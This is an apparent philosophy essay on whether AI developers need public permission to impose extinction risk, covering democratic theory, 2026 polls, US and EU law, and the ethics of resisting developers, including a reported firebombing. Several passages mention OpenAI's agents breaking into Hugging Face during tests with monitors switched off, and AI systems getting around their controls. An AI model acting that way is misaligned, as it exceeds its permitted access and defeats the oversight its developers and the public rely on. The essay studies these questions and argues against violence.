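The argument that a dangerous project needs this kind of permission has four premises:

1. People whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. When people disagree about a matter they share, they should settle it as equals.
3. Knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give anyone a right to decide for them.
4. Whether to run a project that might kill everyone is a matter shared by everyone it might kill.

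If all four are true, the company may not run its machine until it gets approval through a procedure in which the islanders have an equal say.

Political theorists call the first premise the *all-affected principle*. Robert Goodin pointed out in a 2007 article that it is circular. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. The neighbouring islands are in danger, and so have a claim to a vote, only if the islanders decide to switch the machine on. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most questions means nearly everyone alive. That would be unworkable for a town's bus timetable, but it is much less strange for a machine that could kill nearly everyone.

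The principle also gives too many people a say. Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors, who don't get to vote on whom she marries even though her choice may affect them more than any law ever will. None of the suitors has a right to marry her, whereas each islander has a right not to be killed and, if Steigleder is correct, a right not to be endangered without sufficient reason. The premise is more plausible if it covers only decisions that put people's rights at stake. This doesn't bring back the problem of paralysis, because people can have their say through general rules. For example, residents elect the council that sets the speed limit instead of voting on each journey.

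Thomas Christiano defends the second premise in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People who live together disagree about what is just, and each person's judgement tends to favour their own interests. If one group imposes its view, everyone else can see that their judgement counts for less. An equal vote treats people as equals in a way they can all recognise, even when they lose. Christiano adds that an equal say is fair only when people have roughly equal stakes. He has doubted that a global democracy would meet this condition, because most international decisions matter far more to some countries than to others. A risk of human extinction meets the condition unusually well, because the dying woman and the teenager could both lose all their remaining years, even though the teenager has more of them.

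The company might answer that it has studied the machine for years and the islanders haven't. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund replies to such experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The surgeon who operates without asking may know exactly what is best for her patient, and the company's claim is weaker than hers because its expertise is in machines. That expertise may help it estimate the 1%, but it doesn't show whether a 1% chance of death is worth five extra years. People also disagree about who the experts are. Hinton and LeCun have both spent their careers on AI, and anyone who wanted to let experts decide would first have to choose between them.

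Estlund doesn't think authority always needs a vote. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who tells an uninjured passenger to help the wounded has authority over him, whether or not he agrees, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. If a volcano were about to erupt and only the company's engineers could stop it, they might briefly have similar authority. But a company that wants to make people better off, and has years to ask them, can't claim this kind of authority.

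Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) argues that people have a right not to have incompetent groups make high-stakes decisions for them. If a jury convicts a man without listening to the evidence, he has good reason to deny that its verdict binds him. Brennan thinks the same applies to voters, who are often badly informed. This is a serious problem for a snap referendum, but it doesn't give the company the authority to decide, because the company isn't impartial. If the voters are incompetent, nobody has yet given permission. The obvious remedy is a better procedure, with independent experts, public hearings and time to think, much as a court gives jurors evidence before asking for a verdict.

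### A greenlight for AGI

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), Lazar and Pascal apply this argument to AI. They complain that public debate has focused on guardrails, or rules to limit the harm AGI does, and skipped the question of whether to build it. They want a democratic "greenlight" before AGI is built. They argue that a company's board can't stand in for everyone whose life the technology would change, even if the company's structure is meant to serve the public. They also distinguish democratic control from the "democratic inputs" that some laboratories have invited. A company that asks for inputs still chooses the questions, and Lazar and Pascal expect its investors to win when the answers would cost them money.

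They think that even a safe AGI could be so good at governing that people would gradually let it set their priorities as well as carry them out, and would stop governing themselves without ever having decided to. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a risk of extinction, and anyone deciding whether to permit AGI would have to consider more than whether the system is safe.

Companies can imitate public institutions without gaining public authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) discusses AI developers that write "constitutions" for their models, and Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about what people may post. Such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but they don't justify its having the power to make them. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, so his claim is that the public won't accept this power as rightful. The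 procedures also don't establish that the company actually has a right to it. A well-run appeals process for islanders who object to the machine wouldn't give the company the authority to impose the risk, because the process would still be the company's own.

In 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for people across much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* notes that this never happened and calls what the companies are doing tyranny. That word is too strong for selling a chatbot that people can ignore, but it is less of an exaggeration when people impose a risk of death that nobody can refuse and that they have said they think is real.

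### A 60% majority

Suppose the island council holds a referendum. The island has 800,000 adults and 200,000 children. Every adult votes, and 60% support the project. It wins by 480,000 votes to 320,000, but fewer than half of the 1,000,000 people at risk have agreed to it.

The 320,000 can't object merely because they lost. Legislatures already make decisions that will kill some of the people who voted against them. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash is roughly 1%, about the same as an islander's chance of dying in the project, and people who want lower speed limits have to accept the current ones. But road deaths come a few at a time, so those people can use this year's deaths to argue for a lower limit next year. Part of the reason for accepting defeat in a vote is the chance of winning a later one, and the losers here will never get that chance if the machine fails.

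This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority, or a second vote after a year's delay. A two-thirds rule would have stopped the project. But such a rule can also keep people in danger. If the machine is the only protection against a volcano with a 5% chance of killing everyone, a two-thirds rule lets 34% of the voters keep the island in the greater danger. The higher threshold should therefore apply to the more dangerous option, which isn't always the new one.

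The minority might also argue that the majority had no right to risk their lives. Christiano accepts that a democratic majority loses its authority when it violates the basic rights of some citizens. It couldn't vote to kill 10,000 people so that the rest could live longer. It is less clear whether the project violates basic rights, because those who voted for it face the same danger as those who voted against, so nobody is treating the minority as inferior. Much depends on the purpose of the risk. A majority can plausibly make everyone face a 1% risk to escape a 5% one, but its authority to impose that risk for the sake of prosperity is much more doubtful, for the reasons Steigleder gives for requiring special justification of catastrophic risks.

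The children have a separate complaint, that excluding them from the vote makes the average voter older. On Bostrom's figures, people with eight years left to live do best with a much earlier and riskier launch than people with 60 years left. If people vote in their own interests, the result will therefore favour more risk than the population as a whole should want. Many parents will vote with their children in mind, which reduces the problem. Giving parents an extra vote for each child, or appointing a guardian who could delay the project on the children's behalf, would reduce it further.

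If an accident could also kill three million people on the neighbouring islands, the referendum doesn't give the company permission to endanger them. The council has authority only over its own islanders, so it can't give the company authority over the neighbours. Even if every islander voted yes, they would only have agreed among themselves to endanger other people, as the company had done before the vote.

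### One country's vote

The same applies to a national vote on a risk of human extinction. The United States has about 340 million people, roughly 4% of the world's population. If Americans approved a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 96% of the expected deaths would be in other countries. Even a unanimous vote would give the developer consent only from Americans.

An American government could fairly reply that states routinely endanger foreigners, by burning coal or building nuclear power stations near a border, and that the International Law Commission's articles let a project go ahead after consultation. But a rule that lets a state proceed over its neighbours' objections doesn't show that they have agreed, and it is much easier to justify for a power station than for a project that could kill everyone.

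A state has more authority to refuse such a project than to permit it. If it forbids its own companies to build superintelligence, it is governing people and places it is entitled to govern. Foreigners who hoped for a cure have lost something, and Bostrom would say some of them have lost their lives. But they have a right not to be killed, whereas they had no right to make an American company invent the cure.

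It is unclear who could give permission on behalf of the world. In the UN General Assembly, India, with 1.4 billion people, has one vote, and so does Tuvalu, with about 10,000. Many governments vote there without having consulted their own people. In the Security Council, any of five countries can block a decision. A treaty that most governments had joined after public debate at home would be a rough substitute for a global vote, but much better than the approval of one company or state.

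Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prevent anyone from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He leaves open building it later, but says such an irreversible choice belongs to "humanity as a whole" and shouldn't be made by default in a race. For the most dangerous systems below that limit, he wants developers to guarantee safety before they start development, not just before release.

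In a later chapter, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that no existing institution could house such a project without inviting an attack, because its rivals would fear it whether or not it could control the system. If he is right, requiring the world's permission now amounts to a ban, since nobody can give it, and Aguirre would accept that. A defender of faster development can fairly complain that "ask first" sounds more open-minded than it is. But the lack of anyone who can give permission doesn't transfer the decision to whoever owns the most computers, just as being unable to reach a house's owner doesn't entitle a builder to knock down a wall.

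### What the law does not forbid

Developers might argue that they don't need permission, because people in a free society may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. This rule has protected many inventors from officials and neighbours who disliked novelty, and it is a good rule for deciding when the state may punish someone. It is a much less reliable guide to whether someone is wronging other people, since a legislature may not have thought about a danger yet.

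In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic without testing whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to show that the drug was safe. Officials could seize it mainly because the label called it an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it had none. Congress changed the law the next year so that companies had to show a new drug was safe before selling it. The company had wronged its customers as much as it would have if the new law had already been in force.

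Requiring prior approval also causes harm that is easy to overlook. A regulator who approves a drug that kills people will have to explain it to their families, but if she delays a drug that would have saved as many, most families of those who died waiting will never know. People who would benefit from a new technology often can't lobby for it because they don't know they would benefit or haven't yet imagined the technology, while the companies and workers it threatens know who they are. A rule that nobody may act without permission therefore favours the status quo, which includes the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites.

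Much of this dispute is about what should happen by default while the evidence is incomplete. Under the *precautionary principle*, people should guard against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. In the mild version that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A developer could accept this version and still go ahead without asking anyone's permission. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

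*Permissionless innovation*, a phrase Adam Thierer used as the title of a 2014 book, is the opposite default. People may try new technologies unless a critic can show that they will do serious harm, and society deals with other problems as they appear. Its defenders point to the internet, which nobody could have justified to a licensing board in advance because nobody knew what it would be used for.

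Both defaults fail if people apply them to everything. Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of precaution forbids every option, because every option carries some risk. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and on the volcanic island, running the machine and leaving it off would both be risky. Stephen Gardiner avoids this problem by limiting precaution to cases where people can't assign reliable probabilities, where one option could end in disaster, and where they care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the safe option. Critics of AI development can argue that it meets all three conditions. Bostrom would deny that it meets the third, because he thinks everybody alive today dies anyway under the "safe" option.

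Permissionless innovation depends on learning from mistakes. That works well for an AI system that recommends films or reads X-rays, because a bad one hurts a limited number of people and its makers can fix or withdraw it. But nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone, and Thierer himself accepts precaution when a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A developer might deny that the harm from superintelligence is immediate, but by the time it is, it may be too late to prevent. If a project's failure could be total and permanent, it makes more sense for the developer to have to persuade the public than the other way round. Most AI products could still go on sale without anyone's approval, as they do now.

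### What the public has said

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, would put the burden on developers. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The institute, whose executive director is Aguirre, campaigns against the race to build advanced AI.

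The condition about scientists addresses the danger, and the condition about buy-in addresses the complaint that nobody asked the public. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how strongly, or who will measure it. Buy-in is also only public acceptance, which a company might win with good advertising or an appealing product. It makes more sense as an additional requirement for a government considering lifting a ban, since the government would then be responsible for the decision.

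On present evidence, the condition isn't met in the United States. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe, and 5% supported the status quo, which the institute described as fast, unregulated development. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the result.

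The survey's wording may partly explain the result. Few people will say they want something before it is safe, and developers would not describe their own work as "fast, unregulated." The Future of Life Institute's fuller analysis of the survey (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Those figures add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have agreed with whatever sounded careful. The survey is good evidence that Americans are uneasy, but weaker evidence of which policy they would choose once they knew its drawbacks.

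The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further than the data when he took the 5% to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*), since some of the other 95% may have had no opinion. A less pointed study, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), found that US adults have mixed views about AI's implications. The two results are compatible, because a person can like an AI that drafts letters and still fear one that outthinks every human.

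In an exit poll from the US elections of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems. Democrats won both houses, and Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI.

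It is hard to tell what the mandate is for. The exit poll's figure combines AI with data centres and doesn't show what those voters wanted done about either. Someone worried about her electricity bill and someone worried about extinction could give the same answer, and so could someone who wanted AI to go faster. The ballot measures are real collective decisions, and within their limits they bind the companies. But a town that refuses a data centre because of its noise or water use, or welcomes one for the tax revenue, hasn't decided whether to permit the danger from AI that might be trained there.

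### What governments have permitted

Lazar and Pascal blamed "a few people at very few companies" for choosing to pursue AGI. By 2026 the choice was no longer only theirs, because governments had heard the warnings and let the work continue. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Someone could reasonably argue that this amounts to permission, since Americans elected him.

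In context, Trump's remarks look less like a decision to permit the risk. He was announcing that the government would call AI "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams took his remarks to show that he didn't know "super intelligence" had a specific meaning. A leader who hasn't understood a risk can hardly have decided that the public should bear it. A speech also isn't a law, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI legislation by early December.

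Congress's silence could count as permission if Congress had considered the risk and chosen to allow it, but much of its debate has been about which level of government should make the rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote left states free to regulate, but it doesn't show that senators were content to let anyone build superintelligence.

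#### The White House accord

The federal government's arrangements are voluntary. In June 2026 the president ordered a scheme under which the government could examine the most capable models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules. The main objection to the result is that the rules are private, as Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). A company can't claim that the public has permitted a risk if the public can't read the terms on which the company may impose it.

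On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both. The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these promises into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

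According to CNA's early December report *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same date.

These controls may well prevent accidents. OpenAI might have stopped its tests before the attack on Hugging Face if an auditor had been asking why the monitors were off. But the auditor checks whether the company's controls work, and nobody in the scheme is responsible for deciding whether the company should take the risk at all. The final check is a committee of the company's own directors, the kind of body that Lazar and Pascal say can't represent the public. In the accord, the developers promise how they will behave while they do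 something that no federal law forbids.

#### State and European law

State laws have more force. Crowell & Moring describes a wave of them that require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits. California already had a law requiring safety plans and incident reports, and in October it added a process for validating AI auditors. The legislatures that passed these laws were elected, so they have some claim to speak for the people of their states. But they have mostly decided what developers must disclose, so a company that publishes an alarming safety plan and follows it may have complied in full.

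Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

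A company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, but that alone doesn't disqualify the Act as authorisation, since drivers don't need approval for each journey either. The European Parliament and the member states' governments considered these models, including the chance of large-scale harm, and set conditions for selling them. A developer that meets the conditions can fairly tell Europeans that their representatives have allowed its product, but not that those representatives have accepted a 10% chance of extinction, because nobody put that question to them. The Act mainly covers products on the European market. It gives the EU much less control over a system that a company trains in California and uses only in its own laboratory, even though an accident there could also kill Europeans.

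#### Bills that would require permission

Two bills before Congress would change the American position in different ways. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would give the federal government a power to refuse that it now lacks, but a developer could continue until an official had shown that the danger was imminent. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it so that stronger state laws would stay in force.

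The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This would be full authorisation, at least for Americans, because a public body would examine each system and could refuse it. The bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors announced it in September. The election has improved its chances, but Trump is still president and can veto it.

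The bill has weaknesses even for people who support its aim. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might find that this covers products already on sale, which is probably not what most of the bill's supporters intend. Approval before deployment also comes late, because a department that examined only finished systems would have had nothing to refuse until after the attack on Hugging Face. The department's rules would have to cover training and testing as well, which is closer to what Aguirre proposes.

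## When a risky developer may be obstructed or resisted

Neither bill has become law, and someone who thinks disaster is close may not want to wait for Congress. Suppose the island council hasn't met, the company plans to throw the switch tomorrow, and an islander is outside the plant. She could plead with the engineers, sit down in front of the gate, cut the power or attack the director. Even if the project is wrong and nobody has authorised it, that doesn't settle which of these she is permitted to do.

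### The limits on defensive force

Philosophers usually allow defensive force only within four limits:

1. *Liability*: the person it harms has lost, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in order to avert the threat.
2. *Necessity*: no less harmful means would avert the threat.
3. *Proportionality*: the force doesn't do too much harm for the amount it prevents.
4. *Reasonable prospect of success*: the force has a fair chance of averting the threat.

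In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) separates liability from desert. If someone deserves to suffer, that is a reason to hurt him even when hurting him protects nobody, but liability gives no such reason. A director who is reaching to switch on a risky system may be liable to a hard shove, but that liability doesn't justify kicking him once he is on the floor and the power is off, because the kick would protect nobody.

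Using force against someone who isn't liable wrongs him. McMahan accepts that the need to avert a disaster might justify it anyway. Philosophers call this a *lesser-evil* justification. It requires the harm prevented to be much greater than the harm done, because the person harmed did nothing to bring it on himself.

### The conscientious driver

McMahan imagines a man who keeps his car in good condition and always drives carefully. A freak event sends the car towards a pedestrian, and it will kill her unless she destroys it, which would kill him. He is not to blame, but McMahan thinks he is liable to be killed in her defence because he chose to drive for his own purposes, knowing that this put other people at a small risk. Since one of them has to bear all the harm, McMahan thinks it is fairer that the driver does. He admits that the moral difference between them is slight, so if the pedestrian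 could save herself by accepting a minor injury and giving the driver a nonlethal one, she might have to do that.

McMahan contrasts the driver with a man whose phone a villain has secretly connected to a bomb. If the man presses "send", somebody will die, but he couldn't have foreseen it, so he isn't responsible and isn't liable. The technician who starts the island's machine with no way of knowing it is dangerous is in the same position. The directors are more like the driver, except that they know their risk is large. On McMahan's view, liability comes in degrees and rises with blame, so a reckless director is liable to more harm than a careful driver.

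In *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Burri proposes that an activity is foreseeably risky if people may do it only while taking certain precautions. Driving meets this test, but making a phone call doesn't. Developing advanced AI clearly meets it, since developers say they have to test and contain their systems.

On McMahan's account, good motives alone don't protect a person from liability, so a developer can't escape it just by saying that it is working to cure diseases. He considers an ambulance driver whose vehicle goes out of control, and finds no principled place to draw a line between the driver, a father taking his child to the doctor and a man going to the shops. However, if the company runs its machine because that is the only way to stop the volcano, and is right to do so, this justification protects its directors from liability. McMahan thinks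 that people whom a justified act would wrong may still defend themselves, while outsiders must stay neutral. So whether a stranger may help an islander resist can depend on whether the project is justified, which is what people disagree about.

In *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), Jonathan Quong argues that the driver isn't liable. On his view, a person becomes liable by acting as if someone lacked a right that she has. Careful driving benefits nearly everyone and spreads a small risk fairly, so the pedestrian has no right against it, and the driver hasn't disregarded her rights. Quong thinks that she may still defend herself and that the driver may fight back.

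The philosopher Helen Frowe replied in 2021 that the benefits of other people's journeys can't justify a particular driver's journey. Suppose a drive to the cinema and a ride on a horse each have a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, and each gives somebody an equally pleasant afternoon. Frowe thinks the two are morally equivalent, however useful buses and delivery vans may be. In her view, the risk-taker's willingness to bear the harm if things go wrong helps to make such risks permissible. The pedestrian can't demand that the driver stay at home, but she can demand that he not shift the harm from his outing onto her, so he may not fight back if she defends herself.

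On Frowe's argument, a company can't defend its project by citing the benefits of earlier technologies, such as vaccines and electric light, because the project didn't produce them. The company also can't promise compensation for a failure that would leave nobody to compensate. Her account covers risks that people take for their own benefit, so a company could try to escape it by claiming to act for others, but that claim is difficult to reconcile with being publicly traded.

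### Risking harm and causing it

In McMahan's example, the driver has already lost control of his car. Frowe thinks this matters, because the pedestrian may stop the car from hitting her but may not kill the driver in his garage to avoid the tiny chance that he will lose control later. Someone who takes a risk becomes liable to defensive force only when the risk will otherwise turn into unjust harm and proportionate force against him would prevent it.

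This protects the directors in the island case more than one might expect. In 99 cases out of 100 the machine would harm nobody, so the islander would have no harm to avert, and on the night before she can't know which case she is in. Someone can therefore wrong people by imposing a risk on them without becoming liable to serious harm.

The revolver case makes this hard to accept without qualification. A bystander who sees a man aiming at a sleeper surely doesn't have to find out where the bullet is before stopping him. The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan explains this by the shooter's culpability. In her view, he created the uncertainty, so he should bear the consequences, and a defender who kills him acts permissibly even if the chamber was empty.

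McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, tests Ferzan's view with a variation on the original case. A villain convinces a woman that she is taking part in a psychology experiment, that her gun holds a blank, and that the man she aims at is only pretending to be afraid. The man believes she is a psychopath who forces people to play roulette. Everything looks the same to him as before, but the woman is innocent, so on Ferzan's view he isn't justified in shooting her. McMahan objects that the law could hardly permit him to shoot in one case and forbid it in the other when he can't tell them apart. He also asks what someone must be culpable for before shooting them is justified. A motorist who is lying to his wife over the phone is culpable for something, but that doesn't give pedestrians a right to shoot him.

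On Ferzan's view, whether a developer may be resisted would depend heavily on the developer's motives and knowledge. A director who thinks the danger is 1% and doesn't care is much closer to the man with the revolver than one who has honestly concluded that the danger is negligible. An outsider usually can't tell which she is dealing with, and one company may employ both.

### Prohibition with compensation

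A community that wants to stop a risky act doesn't need to show that anyone is liable to attack. Nozick thought it may forbid acts that only *might* violate rights, provided it compensates the people the ban disadvantages, such as someone with epilepsy who is barred from driving. That person's neighbours should pay the compensation because they gain from the ban.

Nozick required them to pay the driver enough to remove his disadvantage compared with other people, such as the extra cost of getting to work, but not everything that driving was worth to him. Suppose the island council bans the project, ending the careers of its 200 engineers, and pays each of them $400,000 while they retrain. The total is $80 million, or $80 per islander, which is a low price for escaping a 1% risk of death. Like the owner of the risky factory, the company's owners would get nothing for their lost profits. If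 the council banned every computer on the island to be safe, it would owe much more money to many more people.

The principle compensates only the people whom a ban restrains, so it leaves out the dying woman who was hoping for a cure, even though she loses more than any engineer does. Nozick could say that she never had a right to the cure. That may be true, but islanders who vote for the ban should at least count her loss against it.

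Nozick considered the principle that nobody may forbid an act that is harmless unless the agent later makes another major decision to do wrong. Under this principle, the islanders could forbid the company from throwing the switch, but not from building a machine that it might never use. That would be a poor rule for AI, because a system can do damage during development without anyone deciding to release it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

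Nozick applied the same reasoning to people who enforce their own rights. He asked what the main protective association in a society without a government may do about a loner who punishes wrongdoers by his own unreliable methods. He concluded that it may stop him because his methods put innocent people at risk, but that it then owes him protection in return. The islander outside the plant is such a loner if she means to use force based on her own estimate. Whatever entitles the community to stop the company for endangering people may also entitle it to stop her.

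### The argument from enormous stakes

Proportionality compares the harm force does with the harm it averts. In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) argues that risk is rarely or never a harm in itself. He points out that this creates a puzzle about pure risk, because force used to stop it seems to avert no harm. One possible solution is to count expected harm, so that a one-in-six chance of death counts as a sixth of a death. This would let a bystander knock the revolver away and perhaps break the shooter's wrist.

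The same method gives alarming results when the numbers are large. A 1% risk of human extinction counts as 80 million deaths, and it would be hard to do more harm than that by force, so almost any force against a developer could count as proportionate. The multiplication is correct, but proportionality is only one of the four limits, and anyone who justifies force by this calculation alone is assuming that it satisfies the other three.

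It also assumes that somebody knows the 1%, but experts dispute the estimates for AI. In its court case with Elon Musk, OpenAI tried to exclude the testimony of Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, Sam Altman signed a statement with Russell in 2023 calling the risk of extinction a global priority. OpenAI's objection looks opportunistic, but that doesn't make Russell right. Disputed evidence can be a good reason to demand a pause because, unlike a killing, a pause can be reversed if the fear proves mistaken.

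The unilateralist's curse makes this problem worse. If 10,000 worried people each estimate the danger, with independent errors drawn from a bell curve, about 13 will overestimate it by more than three standard deviations. If any of them may act alone, the one who does will probably be one of those 13. That person will also be among the least likely to notice the error, since someone who badly overestimates a danger thinks everyone else is complacent.

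Even if the danger is real, violence would probably not reduce it. Frowe has explored an account on which force counts as defensive only if it is a means of averting a threat. Killing an executive wouldn't destroy his company's knowledge or stop its rivals. If an attack slowed the most careful developer, a careless one might take the lead. An attack might also push the work into secret military sites. If it raised the chance of extinction by even one hundredth of a percentage point, that would be 800,000 expected deaths by the attacker's own arithmetic. Enormous stakes magnify the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of a success, and the attacker can't reliably tell which he is bringing about.

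Necessity fails too, because peaceful means remain, including the courts as well as the bills and ballot measures. Nagle (2026), in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, reports that four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them developing more advanced systems. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, gives the filing date as 12 November. He considers the evidence that AI systems have got around their controls credible but the claims about existential danger speculative, which suggests the case will be hard to win. Lawsuits are slow and this one could fail, but it is still a better option than violence, which probably won't work.

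An attack on an AI company's offices could hurt cleaners, receptionists and visitors, and McMahan (2018) holds that an innocent bystander doesn't forfeit the right not to be killed. Other employees are a harder case. McMahan's earlier paper describes an official who writes dishonest legal arguments that allow others to torture. The official is responsible for the torture even though he isn't present, whereas a murderer's mother isn't responsible for the murder just because she had a child. An engineer who knowingly disables a safeguard is closer to the official, and a payroll clerk is closer to the mother. But even the official is liable only to harm that would help prevent the torture. Hurting one engineer among thousands would prevent nothing, so at most it would be punishment, which is a matter for a court.

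The last objection is that the argument would permit too many people to attack others. Somebody could multiply Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day by the length of a proposed pause and conclude that those campaigning for it are about to cause tens of millions of deaths. He could then claim a right to attack them, or the senators who vote with them. An opponent of vaccination could claim the same right against doctors. A defender of the argument can reply that it permits attacks only by people whose fears are true, but every attacker thinks his fears are true, so a rule that each person applies to himself doesn't protect anyone else.

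This doesn't rule out defensive force in every imaginable case. If the islander *knew* that the machine would kill everyone, saw the director's hand on the switch and could get no help, she could justifiably knock him down. Critics of AI are in a very different situation. The danger they see is disputed and spread over several companies and countries, and no one person controls it.

### Attacks on AI developers

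Prosecutors say that at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was injured. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and contained threats against Altman. California charged him with offences including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, and federal prosecutors filed separate charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at another court appearance in July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health.

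Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the same house. Thubron, in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, reports that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. He gives no motive, so we shouldn't count this as an attack over AI. Late in 2025, San Francisco police had warned that a member of the protest group Stop AI might be a violent threat to OpenAI. He disappeared, and other members have publicly asked him to get in touch.

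Groups that campaign against the AI race condemned the firebombing. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, wished Altman and his family safety and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". According to PauseAI's account in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), the accused had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which earned him a warning from a moderator, but he had no other involvement. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the violence, according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

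If the prosecutors are right, the attack shows what was wrong with the argument from enormous stakes. It endangered a guard who had no say over what OpenAI builds, and it didn't slow the company down, since three months later OpenAI was running the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. PauseAI also warned that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone, without support, when they have no peaceful outlet. The group offers no data for this opinion, but it is a sensible reason for companies and police to tolerate a lot of noisy protest.

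### Protest without violence

Islanders need little justification to argue with the engineers, who remain free to carry on. They also need little to boycott the company, because they put pressure on it only by withholding money they never owed it. People who engage in *civil disobedience* break the law openly to persuade others that something must change. *Obstruction* is an attempt to stop the work itself, so it is coercion and needs a stronger justification. Violence injures people or threatens to, and must satisfy all the limits on defensive force.

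A single act can fall under two of these headings. Islanders who sit in front of the plant gate for an afternoon are both disobeying and obstructing, but they mainly want to express their objection. If they keep the gate shut until the company gives up, they have taken the decision away from the council, which is what they accuse the company of doing. They can answer that they are only delaying the company until the council meets, which is a good answer if they leave once it has voted.

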